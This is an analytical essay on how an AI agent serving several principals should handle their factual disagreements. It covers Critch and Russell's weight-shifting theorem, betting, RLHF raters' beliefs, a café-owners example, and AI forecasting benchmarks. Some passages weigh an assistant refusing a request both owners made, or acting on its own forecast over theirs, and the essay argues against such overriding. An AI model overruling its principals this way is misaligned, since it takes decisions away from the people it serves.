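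Other utility functions give different shares. Suppose Alice and Bob's robot can cut each day's cake in any proportion, and both have the same utility for a daily amount x. The table shows Bob's share in a typical run when he says 50% and the truth is 60%.

| Utility of x | Bob's share after 100 cakes | Bob's share after 500 cakes |
|---|---|---|
| x | None | None |
| √x | 1.8% | Less than a millionth of 1% |
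| log x | 11.8% | 0.004% |
| −1/x | 26.8% | 0.6% |

In the first row, an extra slice is worth the same however much cake someone has, so the robot gives everything to whoever has more weight. With diminishing returns, Bob always gets something. The faster his marginal utility falls, the more slowly he loses his share, but in every row it shrinks towards zero.

### Who keeps a share in the long run

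Whether markets take money away from people who forecast badly depends partly on how people save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, describes earlier work by Lawrence Blume and David Easley in which everyone follows the same savings rule and inaccurate forecasters can survive. Sandroni showed that if people choose their own savings and discount the future at the same rate, accurate forecasters drive out inaccurate ones.

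Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result from markets to every Pareto-optimal allocation, so it also applies to a planner or a shared agent that divides goods optimally. A person *vanishes* if their consumption tends to zero over time. Whether this happens depends only on people's beliefs and how much they discount the future.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two factors in a *survival index*, which for independent observations is

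log βᵢ − D(q‖pᵢ).

Here βᵢ is person i's discount factor, the number by which they multiply utility for each period of delay. If a person's index is below someone else's, their weight goes to zero with probability one.

Patience can therefore make up for poor forecasts. Suppose Alice discounts each day's utility by a factor of 0.95 and Bob by 0.98. Alice's forecasts are perfect, but Bob has the higher index. Alice in effect trades later cake for earlier cake, and after 500 cakes Bob's weight is typically about 240 times hers.

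The index does not include the shape of people's utility functions. If total consumption stays within fixed bounds and marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, that shape affects only how fast people with a lower index vanish. If total consumption keeps growing, a person whose marginal utility falls more slowly has an advantage and may survive despite a lower index.

For a market to work like an optimal policy, it must be *complete*, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event. With logarithmic utility and equal patience, each person's share of the wealth then follows the same formula as the weights. Without complete markets, the better forecaster's share may shrink. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two equally patient investors can buy only one asset. One correctly expects the asset to double their money, while the other expects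 it to triple their money and so saves more. The correct investor's share of their combined wealth falls from a half at date 1 to under 2% at date 11. If they could also bet on the return, the correct investor could profit from the other's mistake. A shared agent with a Pareto-optimal policy in effect supplies these missing bets, so its principals don't need an outside market.

The long-run calculations for Alice and Bob assume that neither revises their estimate of how common red cakes are. Suppose instead that both consider 60% and 50% possible, and that Alice initially gives 60% a probability of 70% while Bob gives it 30%. If 60% is correct, both will learn this and their forecasts will converge. If they started with equal weights, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's will settle at 70 to 30, so Bob keeps a permanent share.

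When people estimate continuous quantities instead of choosing from a short list of possibilities, even someone who learns the truth can see their weight shrink to zero. Blume and Easley show that a person who has to estimate more parameters learns more slowly and eventually loses their weight to an equally patient person with a simpler model, if both models include the truth. The loss is gradual. With one extra parameter, the ratio of the second person's weight to the first's grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so going from 100 observations to 10,000 multiplies it by only about ten.

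### When disagreement persists

If two people have equal survival indices but different beliefs, neither vanishes, but their shares can be very unequal at any given time. QuantEcon simulates two people who are equally wrong in opposite directions. One of them has more than 95% of the consumption in 43% of runs after 10 periods, 79% after 100, and 96% after 2,000. The lead keeps switching between them, but each person spends long spells with almost nothing. Surviving in this sense may therefore be of little value to a principal with a limited lifetime.

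With more people, someone's weight can vanish even if they tie for the highest index. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, prove that this can happen when there are at least four possible observations and the person's belief lies among the others' in a particular geometric sense.

Coexistence can be more stable if people pay some attention to the consensus. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, Dindo and Massari (2019) study traders whose forecasts are a fixed mixture of their own view and a forecast derived from market prices. Suppose 60% of cakes are red, Alice's own view is 50% and Bob's is 70%. If both ignored the consensus, Bob's share would eventually vanish, because his divergence is slightly larger. Suppose instead that each forecasts the midpoint between their own view and the consensus, where the consensus is the average of their forecasts weighted by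 their current shares.

When Alice has almost everything, the consensus is close to 50%. Her forecast is then about 50%, while Bob's is about 60%, which is correct, so he starts to gain. When Bob has almost everything, the same process helps Alice, so neither of them vanishes. Dindo and Massari prove that if traders with opposite biases rely on the consensus enough, it becomes more accurate than any trader's own view. They call this learning naive because the traders always mix their own views with the consensus in the same proportions, instead of inferring what they can from prices.

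Dindo and Massari list other models in which people with different beliefs survive, including some with incomplete markets and some in which people dislike not knowing the probabilities. Restrictions on trade can also help people survive by limiting how much they can lose betting on their forecasts. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, propose a welfare criterion for comparing complete markets with ones that have borrowing limits or transaction costs when people's beliefs differ.

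## Whether an agent should settle its principals' bets

Alice and Bob both want their robot to settle their bet on the colour of the cake, because each is 90% sure of winning. But the bet gives them a total of 30 units of utility whatever the colour, while halving the cake would give them 40.

Critch and Russell did not check the bet against the tests that economists had devised a few years earlier to exclude speculation, but with their numbers it fails two of them. Alice gains from the bet only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. No single belief satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues. It also fails the unanimity test of Gayer and colleagues, because by Alice's forecast Bob is giving up a certain 20 for an expected 3.

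Those two failures only leave the bet unranked against halving, but the bet is worse under the belief-neutral criterion. With equal weights, halving has a total value of 40 and the bet has a total value of 30 under every mixture of Alice's and Bob's beliefs. The bet is inefficient even under the version of the criterion without weights. At a 90% chance of red, for instance, it is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. If the robot instead gave Alice the whole cake with a probability of 70% and otherwise halved it, that lottery would still be worth 27 to Alice but would be worth 6 to Bob. At every other mixture, halving or a similar lottery beats the bet in the same way.

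Betting with cake lowers the total utility, since the loser gives up 20 units with their half and the winner gains only 10. Critch and Russell also mention a bet with money, in which two people stake $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Suppose Alice and Bob halve the cake and each stake money worth 10 units on its colour. Each then expects 20 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 28, which is more than they would expect from staking the cake instead, and the total stays at 40. But each expects 35 if the robot stakes both the cake and the money, so both would ask for that and a Pareto-optimal robot would do it. The loser would end up with no cake and less money.

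### A say over facts and a say over interests

An agent can use the better forecaster's knowledge without giving that forecaster more cake. It can average its principals' beliefs once, update the average by Bayes' rule, and keep the weights on their utilities fixed.

Suppose the robot fetches a cake every day. The short road sometimes floods, which ruins the cake. The long road is always safe, but the cake arrives stale and is worth a quarter less to both Alice and Bob. Alice thinks the short road has a 90% chance of being clear on any given day, and Bob thinks the chance is 50%. Every evening the news reports whether the short road flooded. The table compares two robots that start with equal weights.

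| Situation | Robot that pools beliefs | Robot that shifts weight |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Long road, halves the cake | Long road, halves the cake |
| Second day, if the short road was clear on the first | Short road, halves the cake | Short road, all to Alice |
| Second day, if the short road flooded on the first | Long road, halves the cake | Long road, all to Bob |

The short road is worth the risk if it has more than a 75% chance of being clear. The pooled probability starts at 70% and rises to 76% after one clear day, so the first robot switches to the short road. The second robot switches at the same time. But when it gets through on the second day, it has seen two clear days, and Alice's weight has risen to 76%, above the two thirds at which the robot gives her the whole cake.

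Both robots always take the same road, so they learn equally well from Alice's better forecasts. Her record is a good reason to trust her about floods, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to give her Bob's half of the cake.

The pooling robot has a drawback too, because it refuses requests. If Alice and Bob ask it to settle their bet on the colour, it will halve the cake anyway, and each will think the refusal has left them 7 units worse off. Someone who agrees with Mongin that unanimity carries no authority when it rests on opposite beliefs will not mind much. Alice and Bob can also still bet their halves against each other, if each trusts the other to hand over the cake after losing.

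### What the bets are supposed to buy

The simplest argument for shifting weight is that the principals chose it. Alice and Bob each know what the other believes, nobody has tricked them, and both prefer the bet to an equal split. A robot that honours their bet is like someone two friends have asked to hold the stakes.

This argument covers only policies that both principals prefer to the alternative, and a Pareto-optimal policy may not be one of them. In the road example, Bob expects 12.5 from the second day if the robot pools beliefs, but 11.25 if it starts with equal weights and then shifts them, so he would have no reason to agree unless he first bargained for a higher starting weight.

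Critch further argued in a podcast interview with Filan (2020) that Pareto optimality makes agreement more likely. Everyone who negotiates has a fallback, their *best alternative to a negotiated agreement*, and the others can only guess how good it is. If a plan leaves out an improvement that would have helped one side without hurting the other, it may needlessly be worse for someone than their fallback, and the deal collapses. Critch and Russell have in mind a team sharing an office assistant, several countries sharing a security system, and above all two states that might otherwise race to build powerful AI.

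They give no figures for this argument, but adding some shows when it works. Halving is worth 20 to each side and the bet is worth 27, so the bet changes the decision only when at least one side values its fallback at more than 20 and neither values its own at more than 27. Suppose each side values its fallback at 22. If those valuations are right, the bet leads them to give up a total of 44 from going their separate ways for a total of 30.

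Now suppose the fallback is a race for the whole cake, which each side is 80% sure of winning. Each expects 24 from the race, so neither will accept half, but both will accept the bet. Only one of them can win the race, so it would produce at most 30 in total, and the bet produces the same 30 without the rush. The argument is good here, but it depends on the rivals being overconfident. If each gave itself an even chance, the race would be worth 15 to each, and an equal split would be enough to prevent it.

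### Losing influence for being wrong

Bob can lose his share of the cake without having done or wanted anything bad. All he did was expect a green cake.

In *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, Russell (2019) admits that the formula sounds inegalitarian but says any parent will recognise it. In his example, a robot called Robbie is looking after two children. Alice wants to see a film and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Robbie promises them the film if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, and both are happy.

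This case is much milder than the cake. Russell does not say whether Alice would still want the film on a sunny day. If she wouldn't, and Bob wouldn't want the beach in the rain, the children agree about what to do in each kind of weather, and fixed weights lead to the same plan. If each child would want the same treat in any weather, the plan is a bet, but it wastes nothing, because one of them gets their treat whatever happens.

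The formula also has much broader consequences than the promise. If "sure" means a probability of 100%, a sunny day multiplies Alice's weight by zero, and Robbie will disregard her wishes from then on. A parent who takes the children to the beach because it is sunny will still consider Alice's wishes about other things, such as supper.

Forum discussion of the book did not address this. A favourable review, *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, lists "discounting people by how well their beliefs map to reality" among Russell's proposals without discussing it further. That makes the shift in weights sound like a policy Russell favours. In the book, it follows from a theorem that applies only to an agent that must satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle. An agent that gives up the principle can keep its weights fixed.

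Critch does not recommend the rule either. In the interview with Filan, Critch called the theorem descriptive and partly a negative result, adding "I don't think that's how you should do things". Critch's reason is that cooperation and fairness conflict when people join a shared project only because they are wrong about how it will turn out. Critch imagines agreeing to record an interview on a service that the interviewer knows to be careless with private data. Critch expects no trouble and is harmed when the data leaks. A Pareto-optimal agent would repeat that kind of bet at every step for as long as it ran. The worst outcome Critch could foresee from the research was that someone would simply run the formula, and that people would unwittingly sign up to it because their own mistaken forecasts made it look good.

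Filan replied that people already live with institutions of this kind, such as the stock market, where those who know more do better. Critch was not convinced that people are content with this arrangement, and cited the Occupy Wall Street protests. Good forecasts cost money, so the rich can buy better ones and grow richer. Similarly, a wealthy country can afford better models of the world than a poor one, so under this rule it would gain more say over whose interests a jointly owned AI system serves.

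Filan also observed that someone who knows nothing about individual companies can buy an index fund. He did not extend this to shared agents, but a principal can protect themselves in a similar way by adopting the other side's forecast. If Bob tells the robot that he too gives red a 90% chance, the likelihoods match, the weights stay equal, and the robot halves the cake. So people lose influence under this rule only if they back their own judgement against someone they know disagrees. This defence works for anyone who realises how little they know, but it doesn't help the overconfident, who are the most likely to lose.

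A bet between principals also binds people who never chose a forecast. When the principals are states, if a government bets on a green cake and the cake is red, a citizen who expected red loses along with everyone else, and so do people born after the bet. The leaders are closer to Nehring's trustees, who have no right to make mistakes with a child's money, than to two adults dividing a cake. A defender can reply that governments often bind their citizens by treaty, and that citizens don't consent to arms races either. That is a reason to make some agreement, but it is a reason to include a bet only if the governments would have refused a division without one.

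### When the loser wants to leave

Once the robot has seen a green cake, Alice has nothing to gain from the arrangement and may want to end it. Desai and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model, because the principals choose the policy at the start and cannot interfere later.

The option to leave makes the bet worth less to both people even before they see the colour. If the loser could get d by leaving after seeing it, the robot has to make staying worth at least d to the loser to keep both of them in. If d is 10, it can halve the cake with probability one half and otherwise give it all to the winner, which is worth 10 to the loser and 25 to the winner. Each then expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 in advance. In general each expects 27 − 0.35d, so the bet is no better than an equal split when d reaches 20.

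A state that loses influence over a shared AI system still has its engineers and can start building its own. The bet would then only have postponed the race, and the side that starts it would have less to lose than before. This threat limits how much the principals can stake, so the bets are least useful between powerful rivals, for whom Critch and Russell mainly intended them.

The principals could try to make leaving impossible. That would preserve the full bet, but then neither could stop the system if it turned out to be faulty. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually keep some control over a system after building it, and leave this case for later work.

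The problem is milder for the pooling robot. Bob may resent its choice of road after his forecasts have failed, but he still gets half of every cake, so he has much less reason to walk out.

### Reports that win better terms

Bob, like Alice, can gain by falsely reporting 50%. The next table shows what each expects, based on their own real belief, when both choose between reporting honestly and reporting 50%. Alice's figure comes first.

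| | Bob reports honestly | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports honestly | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Alice does better by reporting 50% whatever Bob does, and the same is true of Bob. If both do this, they get 20 each instead of the 27 each would expect if both were honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the outcome is less bad than usual, because lying leads to an equal split and a total of 40, whereas honesty leads to the bet and a total of 30.

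Principals have a reason to lie about their fallbacks as well as their beliefs, and Critch expects them to exaggerate those fallbacks so that the other side will concede a higher starting weight. The paper refers to the economics of *incentive compatibility*, which studies how to design rules that make honesty the best strategy.

Pooling beliefs does not protect against false reports. A friend who averages Ada's and Ben's honest forecasts puts the chance of rain at 45% and picks the museum. If Ada claims to be certain that it will stay dry, the average falls to 30%, and the beach wins by 12.6 to 12. The friend can discourage this by updating the forecast weights, because a single wet Saturday would then permanently reduce the weight on her forecasts to zero. Weight shifting punishes exaggeration in the same way, but more severely. It also rewards a principal more for getting away with a false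 report, because the principal gains influence over everything the agent does.

Many people could not give an exact probability even if they wanted to. A NIPS reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper objected that the model assumes very precise beliefs, and wanted the paper to mention this limitation and cite some of the work on planning with imprecise probabilities. The review of Russell's book raises the related difficulty that a machine would have to work out what people believe while still learning what they want.

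### Whether the principals should disagree at all

All this assumes that Alice and Bob can each know what the other believes and go on disagreeing. But Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people started with the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence.

To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Alice also has private evidence, which could take several forms consistent with C. Since it is common knowledge that she gives red a 90% chance, she must give it 90% whichever form her evidence takes. The shared prior, given only C, averages over these possibilities, so it must also give red 90%. The same argument applied to Bob gives 10%. One prior cannot give both figures, so either Alice and Bob started from different priors or their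 beliefs are not common knowledge.

If they do share a prior, Bob's willingness to bet is evidence that he has seen something Alice hasn't, and she should revise her forecast before agreeing to any bet. Once both have finished revising, they agree and assign the same likelihoods, so a Pareto-optimal agent needs only Harsanyi's fixed weights.

Filan put this to Critch, who considers Aumann's work important but both conditions wildly unrealistic. A person's prior, if people have such a thing, comes from their genes, upbringing and culture, which differ between people. Critch is just as doubtful about common knowledge. Two people who argue about whether anyone needs privacy from AI systems may narrow the question down to whether losing it would cause distress, make opposite predictions, and think they have found their real disagreement. But one of them may count a racing mind and slight sweating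 as distress while the other doesn't. Critch has found that longer conversation always reveals a confusion like this or a difference in information. An agent that settled their bet before then would shift influence from one person to the other because they define "distress" differently.

This answer meets the objection from Aumann's theorem, but it weakens the case for shifting weight just as much, because Critch's theorem also assumes common knowledge. If real disagreements nearly always involve some hidden misunderstanding or unshared evidence, the theorem seldom applies to them, and the principals would do better to keep talking than to bet. Strictly, it applies only to people who understand each other completely and still differ because they started from different priors. Such people may exist, but judging by Critch's remarks, they seem to be rare.

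Critch also pointed out that people can change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new, and called the framework's failure to allow for this a major shortcoming. The agent works from the models that its principals supplied at the start. If Bob reflects a year later and realises that he never had good grounds for expecting a green cake, the agent won't restore any of the weight that his preferences have lost.

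## What an AI serving several people can do about factual disagreement

Critch's agent starts with a complete model of each principal's beliefs and utilities. Developers of the AI systems in use in 2026 usually have much less information. They collect people's choices between answers or plans, and those choices depend on what people expect as well as what they want.

### Ratings that mix beliefs with values

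In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this procedure assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task measures it, and that combining the ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), theoretical arguments for combining people's preferences in AI usually rely on Harsanyi's theorem. But Harsanyi assumed that people assign the same probabilities to events, and raters may not.

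Suppose a user asks how to deal with a father who criticises them constantly. One answer recommends writing him a frank letter, and the other recommends letting it go. Rater 1 thinks the letter has an 80% chance of bringing the user and their father closer, and would like that. Rater 2 thinks it has an 80% chance of driving them apart, and thinks the user would be better off that way.

| Result | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Sum |
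|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, and they grow closer | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Letter, and they grow apart | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Letting it go | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Each rater expects 8 from the letter, so both prefer it, although its total is lower whichever rater is right. Under a standard reward model, a rater picks the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in value between the answers. Here d is 2, so each rater picks the letter 88% of the time. Two raters who both wanted a reconciliation and both thought it 80% likely would produce the same data.

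The difference matters when the reward model scores answers for another user, whose father has said that one more complaint will end all contact. Two raters who wanted a reconciliation would both advise this user not to complain again, but raters 1 and 2 would disagree with each other. The developer can't tell from the earlier ratings whether to expect agreement or disagreement.

A majority vote can be equally misleading. Suppose a third rater shares rater 1's values but gives the letter only a 50% chance of bringing the two closer. This rater prefers letting it go, so the letter wins two votes to one. If all three raters accepted the 50% forecast, each would expect a value of 5 from the letter, and all three would reject it.

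Beliefs affect the ratings real people give. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues recruited 259 people to give feedback on a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

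People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious drives than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash was more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other was. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the effect of mistaken beliefs, using an agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When the agent acted at random half the time, training on ratings based on the assumption that it had perfect control gave an average score of −8.45, against −7.36 for ratings based on the true error rate. But when the agent acted at random only 10% of the time, the mistaken assumption gave the better score, 3.11 against 1.47.

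### Recovering values from choices

One remedy is to model what raters believe. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person comparing two short clips of a robot searching a grid for treasure. The robot takes one step left in the first clip, and in the second it takes two steps that put it in a better position to reach the treasure. The person chooses the first clip because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. A learner that uses the correct layout and treats the person as knowing it will wrongly infer that the person values being on the left.

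Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

The term r is the person's reward for each action a in state s, and V is what the person expects to follow from the clip's final state. The mistake about the grid then affects V but not r. They prove that if r and V together fit all the person's choices between clips, r alone gives the person's ranking of complete futures, even if the person's beliefs are false.

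A developer could try something similar for the letter by asking raters to compare finished stories, in which the father and child have already grown closer or apart, in addition to comparing pieces of advice. The story comparisons would reveal the raters' values, which the developer could combine with a separate forecast, as in the ex post approach. But the proof assumes that the person uses the same rule to imagine how every clip continues, and that nothing in a clip changes the long-run future. The second assumption would fail if the letter could reconcile or divide the family for good.

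Without such assumptions, the evidence can remain ambiguous. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) inferred preferences from the choices of people who might have false beliefs, and found that a few choices often fit several sets of preferences. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out when an explicit model of the rater's beliefs removes the ambiguity. They suggest using large pretrained AI models to build these belief models.

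A simpler remedy is to ask raters for their reasons. The annotators in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their differences, corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally right, after which they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some raters had called hateful and others merely offensive. Most pairs of raters who disagreed had highlighted largely the same words as evidence, and some exactly the same words, so simple misreading can't explain most of the disagreement. Models trained on the data matched the majority's label on about 70% of disputed posts.

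Both of these checks start from ratings that differ, but detecting spurious unanimity requires checking ratings that match. Annotation rules can make this impossible. Annotators for *VAL-Bench* (2025), a test of whether language models take consistent positions, are told to count two responses as agreeing if they reach the same conclusion for different reasons. This rule is sensible for detecting contradictions, but such labels would also hide the conflict over the letter.

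Keeping different groups' feedback apart doesn't solve the problem either, because each group's reward would still mix its values with its forecasts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes systems that train a separate reward model for each segment of the population, or treat every rater as having their own. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a result by Shirali and colleagues that the best single policy for several types of user can be the one that maximises their average reward. Finding that policy may require knowing which rater belongs to which type, and datasets often omit this.

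### A plan that both owners support

An assistant working for a small group can talk to the people concerned as well as analyse old ratings. Suppose Mira and Tom own a café together and an AI assistant manages its opening hours. Both ask the assistant to open the café in the evenings for a year. Mira wants a livelier café and puts the chance of busy evenings at 80%. Tom wants quiet hours with the regulars and puts that chance at 20%. The table shows their gains and losses compared with staying closed in the evenings.

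| Evenings | Mira | Tom | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| Quiet | −6 | +3 | −3 |

Mira expects to gain 3.6 from the plan, and Tom expects to gain 1.6. But Mira gains only if the chance of busy evenings is above 50%, and Tom only if it is below about 43%, so they would not both favour the plan if they agreed on the chance. If their gains are weighted equally, the plan raises the total only if the chance is above 60%.

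The assistant could respond in several ways, each of which avoids Mongin's impossibility theorem by giving up something that the theorem assumes.

| Response | Does the café open? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the disagreement and ask again | If both still want it to | The difference in beliefs, if the owners come to agree; otherwise the assistant's role as an expected-utility maximiser |
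| Add up utilities using the assistant's forecast, say 70% | Yes | Ex ante Pareto |
| Add up utilities using the average of the owners' forecasts | No | Ex ante Pareto, except where the owners agree on the odds |
| Act only on agreement that survives shared information | No | Ex ante Pareto, and a complete ranking of the options |
| Carry out terms that depend on how busy the evenings are | On the terms the owners choose | State-independent utility |

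The assistant can tell Mira and Tom that she supports the plan because she expects crowds and he supports it because he expects none, then ask them again. If both now put the chance of crowds at 50%, Mira will be indifferent and Tom will oppose the plan. If neither changes their mind and both still say yes, the assistant can carry out an informed decision, which in Mongin's view has more authority than a preference it has only inferred.

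*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that AI systems should make real conflicts of values visible instead of smoothing them over. The argument seems at least as strong for conflicts about facts, since evidence might settle them. It also applies to AI mediators such as the Habermas machine, which helps groups find common positions. A mediator that looked only for statements everyone would endorse could stop at "open in the evenings" and leave the underlying disagreement hidden.

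Explaining the disagreement may lead the owners to abandon a plan they both wanted. It also gives each of them bargaining power. Tom, for example, can ask for concessions once he knows how much Mira hopes to gain. And a developer with millions of users can't consult all of them about every decision.

**Using the assistant's forecast.** If the assistant's forecast is 70%, the plan raises the total by 0.5, so the assistant opens the café. Tom gets what he asked for, but by that forecast he will lose 1.9. If the forecast were 50%, the assistant would refuse a request that both owners had made.

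Mira and Tom also haven't chosen to add up their utilities. Under a rule that protects whoever does worst, the café would stay closed even at 70%, because of Tom's loss. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) notes that if an AI system gives a group a single recommendation when the users haven't specified a rule, it also chooses the rule for them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that for high-stakes uses, the choice of rule may need the backing of the people affected or of an institution.

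**Pooling the owners' forecasts.** The average of 80% and 20% is 50%, at which the plan lowers the total by 0.5, so the assistant refuses. Averaging keeps the assistant's own opinions out of the decision, but it also ignores anything the assistant knows about evening trade. Tom could also shift the average with a false report, as Ada could with the weather. If he said 45%, the average would rise to 62.5% and the assistant would approve the plan.

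**Requiring agreement after sharing information.** The assistant could set out what it knows about similar cafés, invite Mira and Tom to add what they know, and act only if both would still gain under one common forecast. Here it can tell from their utilities alone that there is no forecast under which both would gain. The café therefore stays closed in the evenings, which favors anyone who prefers things as they are.

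The assistant shouldn't simply wait for the owners to converge. Aumann's theorem requires a common prior, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops that assumption because it is unlikely to hold even between two people. The assistant could also steer the result by choosing which evidence to show. Dandekar and colleagues' recommendation to show raters how an AI system behaves carries the same risk. They distinguish honest calibration from manipulation by whether the examples are representative.

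*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a much more ambitious version of this idea, in which a very powerful AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown closer to the people they wished to be. In Yudkowsky's later summary, the AI acts only to the extent that most people, with their knowledge and reasoning improved in this way, would want the same things. Correcting everyone's beliefs first would remove the factual disagreement behind the impossibility theorem. But if the AI knew that the evenings would be busy, an informed Mira would still want the plan and an informed Tom wouldn't, so the AI would have no joint wish to act on. The proposal also requires the AI to separate people's values from their beliefs, and to predict how those values would change with learning. The second task is difficult because greater knowledge may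 change what people care about as well as how they pursue it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates this with a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting and becoming chief, and a computer scientist who cares about an abstract mathematical question.

**Writing contingent terms.** Mira and Tom could agree to a one-month trial and decide in advance what to do after each result. Suppose the trial leaves each of them 0.1 worse off and shows whether the evenings will be busy. If the evenings are quiet, the café stops opening in the evenings. If they are busy, it carries on and Mira takes over Tom's evening shifts, which makes her 5 worse off and him 5 better off. Including the effect of the trial, each gains 0.9 if the evenings are busy and loses 0.1 if they are quiet, so both expect to gain if each thinks the chance of busy evenings is above 10%.

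These terms also remove a perverse incentive. Under the original plan, Tom would gain by driving customers away, whereas now both owners want the evenings to be busy. But by their own forecasts, both still prefer the original plan, because Mira expects only 0.7 from the trial and Tom only 0.1. An assistant that follows the ex ante Pareto principle can offer the trial but can't impose it. Like Critch's agent, it would have to let them bet. Contracts also take effort to write and enforce, and they work only for events that both sides can verify.

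### Whether AI forecasts are good enough

Using the assistant's forecast makes sense only if it is more accurate than what the owners could produce themselves. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the evenings turn out busy, Mira scores 0.04 and Tom 0.64, and if they are quiet the scores swap. Their average score is 0.34 either way, while pooling their forecasts into a single forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. So the assistant could easily beat the owners' average score, but it has to score below 0.25 to improve on pooling.

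By July 2026 the best AI systems had caught up with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records, on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this test, which uses real future events. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had reported a human lead of 0.017 Brier points and extrapolated that AI would close it in November 2026. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

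The human forecasts date from 2024 and concern different questions, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty. Other comparisons were less favourable to AI. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that, as of May 2026, AI was approaching the crowd forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus but remained well behind the site's professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses published that August, did not accept that the evidence settled the matter.

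For Mira and Tom, a more important objection concerns market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that when GPT-4.5, an older model, could see the market price, its forecasts correlated with that price at 0.994. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but an independent analysis, *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), raises the same concern. It found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price they were given. After a correction for the number of tests, none of them, including the superforecasters, had beaten the price.

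No prediction market covers the café's evening trade, so the benchmark's other questions, which it generates from sources such as economic and financial data, are a better guide to how well an AI could forecast it. AI systems had matched superforecasters on those questions by May 2026, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in July's preliminary results. An assistant with good local data could use the same skills to estimate evening trade, but it would still lack information that only the owners have, such as which regulars have promised to come.

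The assistant can ask about these things and show how the answers change its forecast. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps a written summary of the evidence alongside its probability estimate and revises both as it searches. The system achieved state-of-the-art results on ForecastBench. Mira and Tom could read such a summary and correct it, which they can't do with only a figure of 70%.

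Even an excellent forecast doesn't entitle the assistant to overrule them. The café is theirs, so Nehring's defence of people's right to make their own mistakes applies. Also, if many groups replace their members' views with forecasts from the same few models, they will make the same mistakes. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that in AI development, disagreement helps people find the truth, and making perspectives uniform loses this benefit.

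### What developers specify

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should treat different principals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, lists three types: Anthropic, *operators* who build products with Claude, and *users* who talk to it. Claude should usually trust them in that order, though not unconditionally. If an operator and a user want different things, Claude should lean towards the operator, unless this would mean, for example, actively harming the user or keeping them from help they urgently need.

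OpenAI uses a similar *chain of command*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that its models should follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour, together with applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, honesty and human agency. The changes OpenAI listed do not include a method for combining the beliefs of several users.

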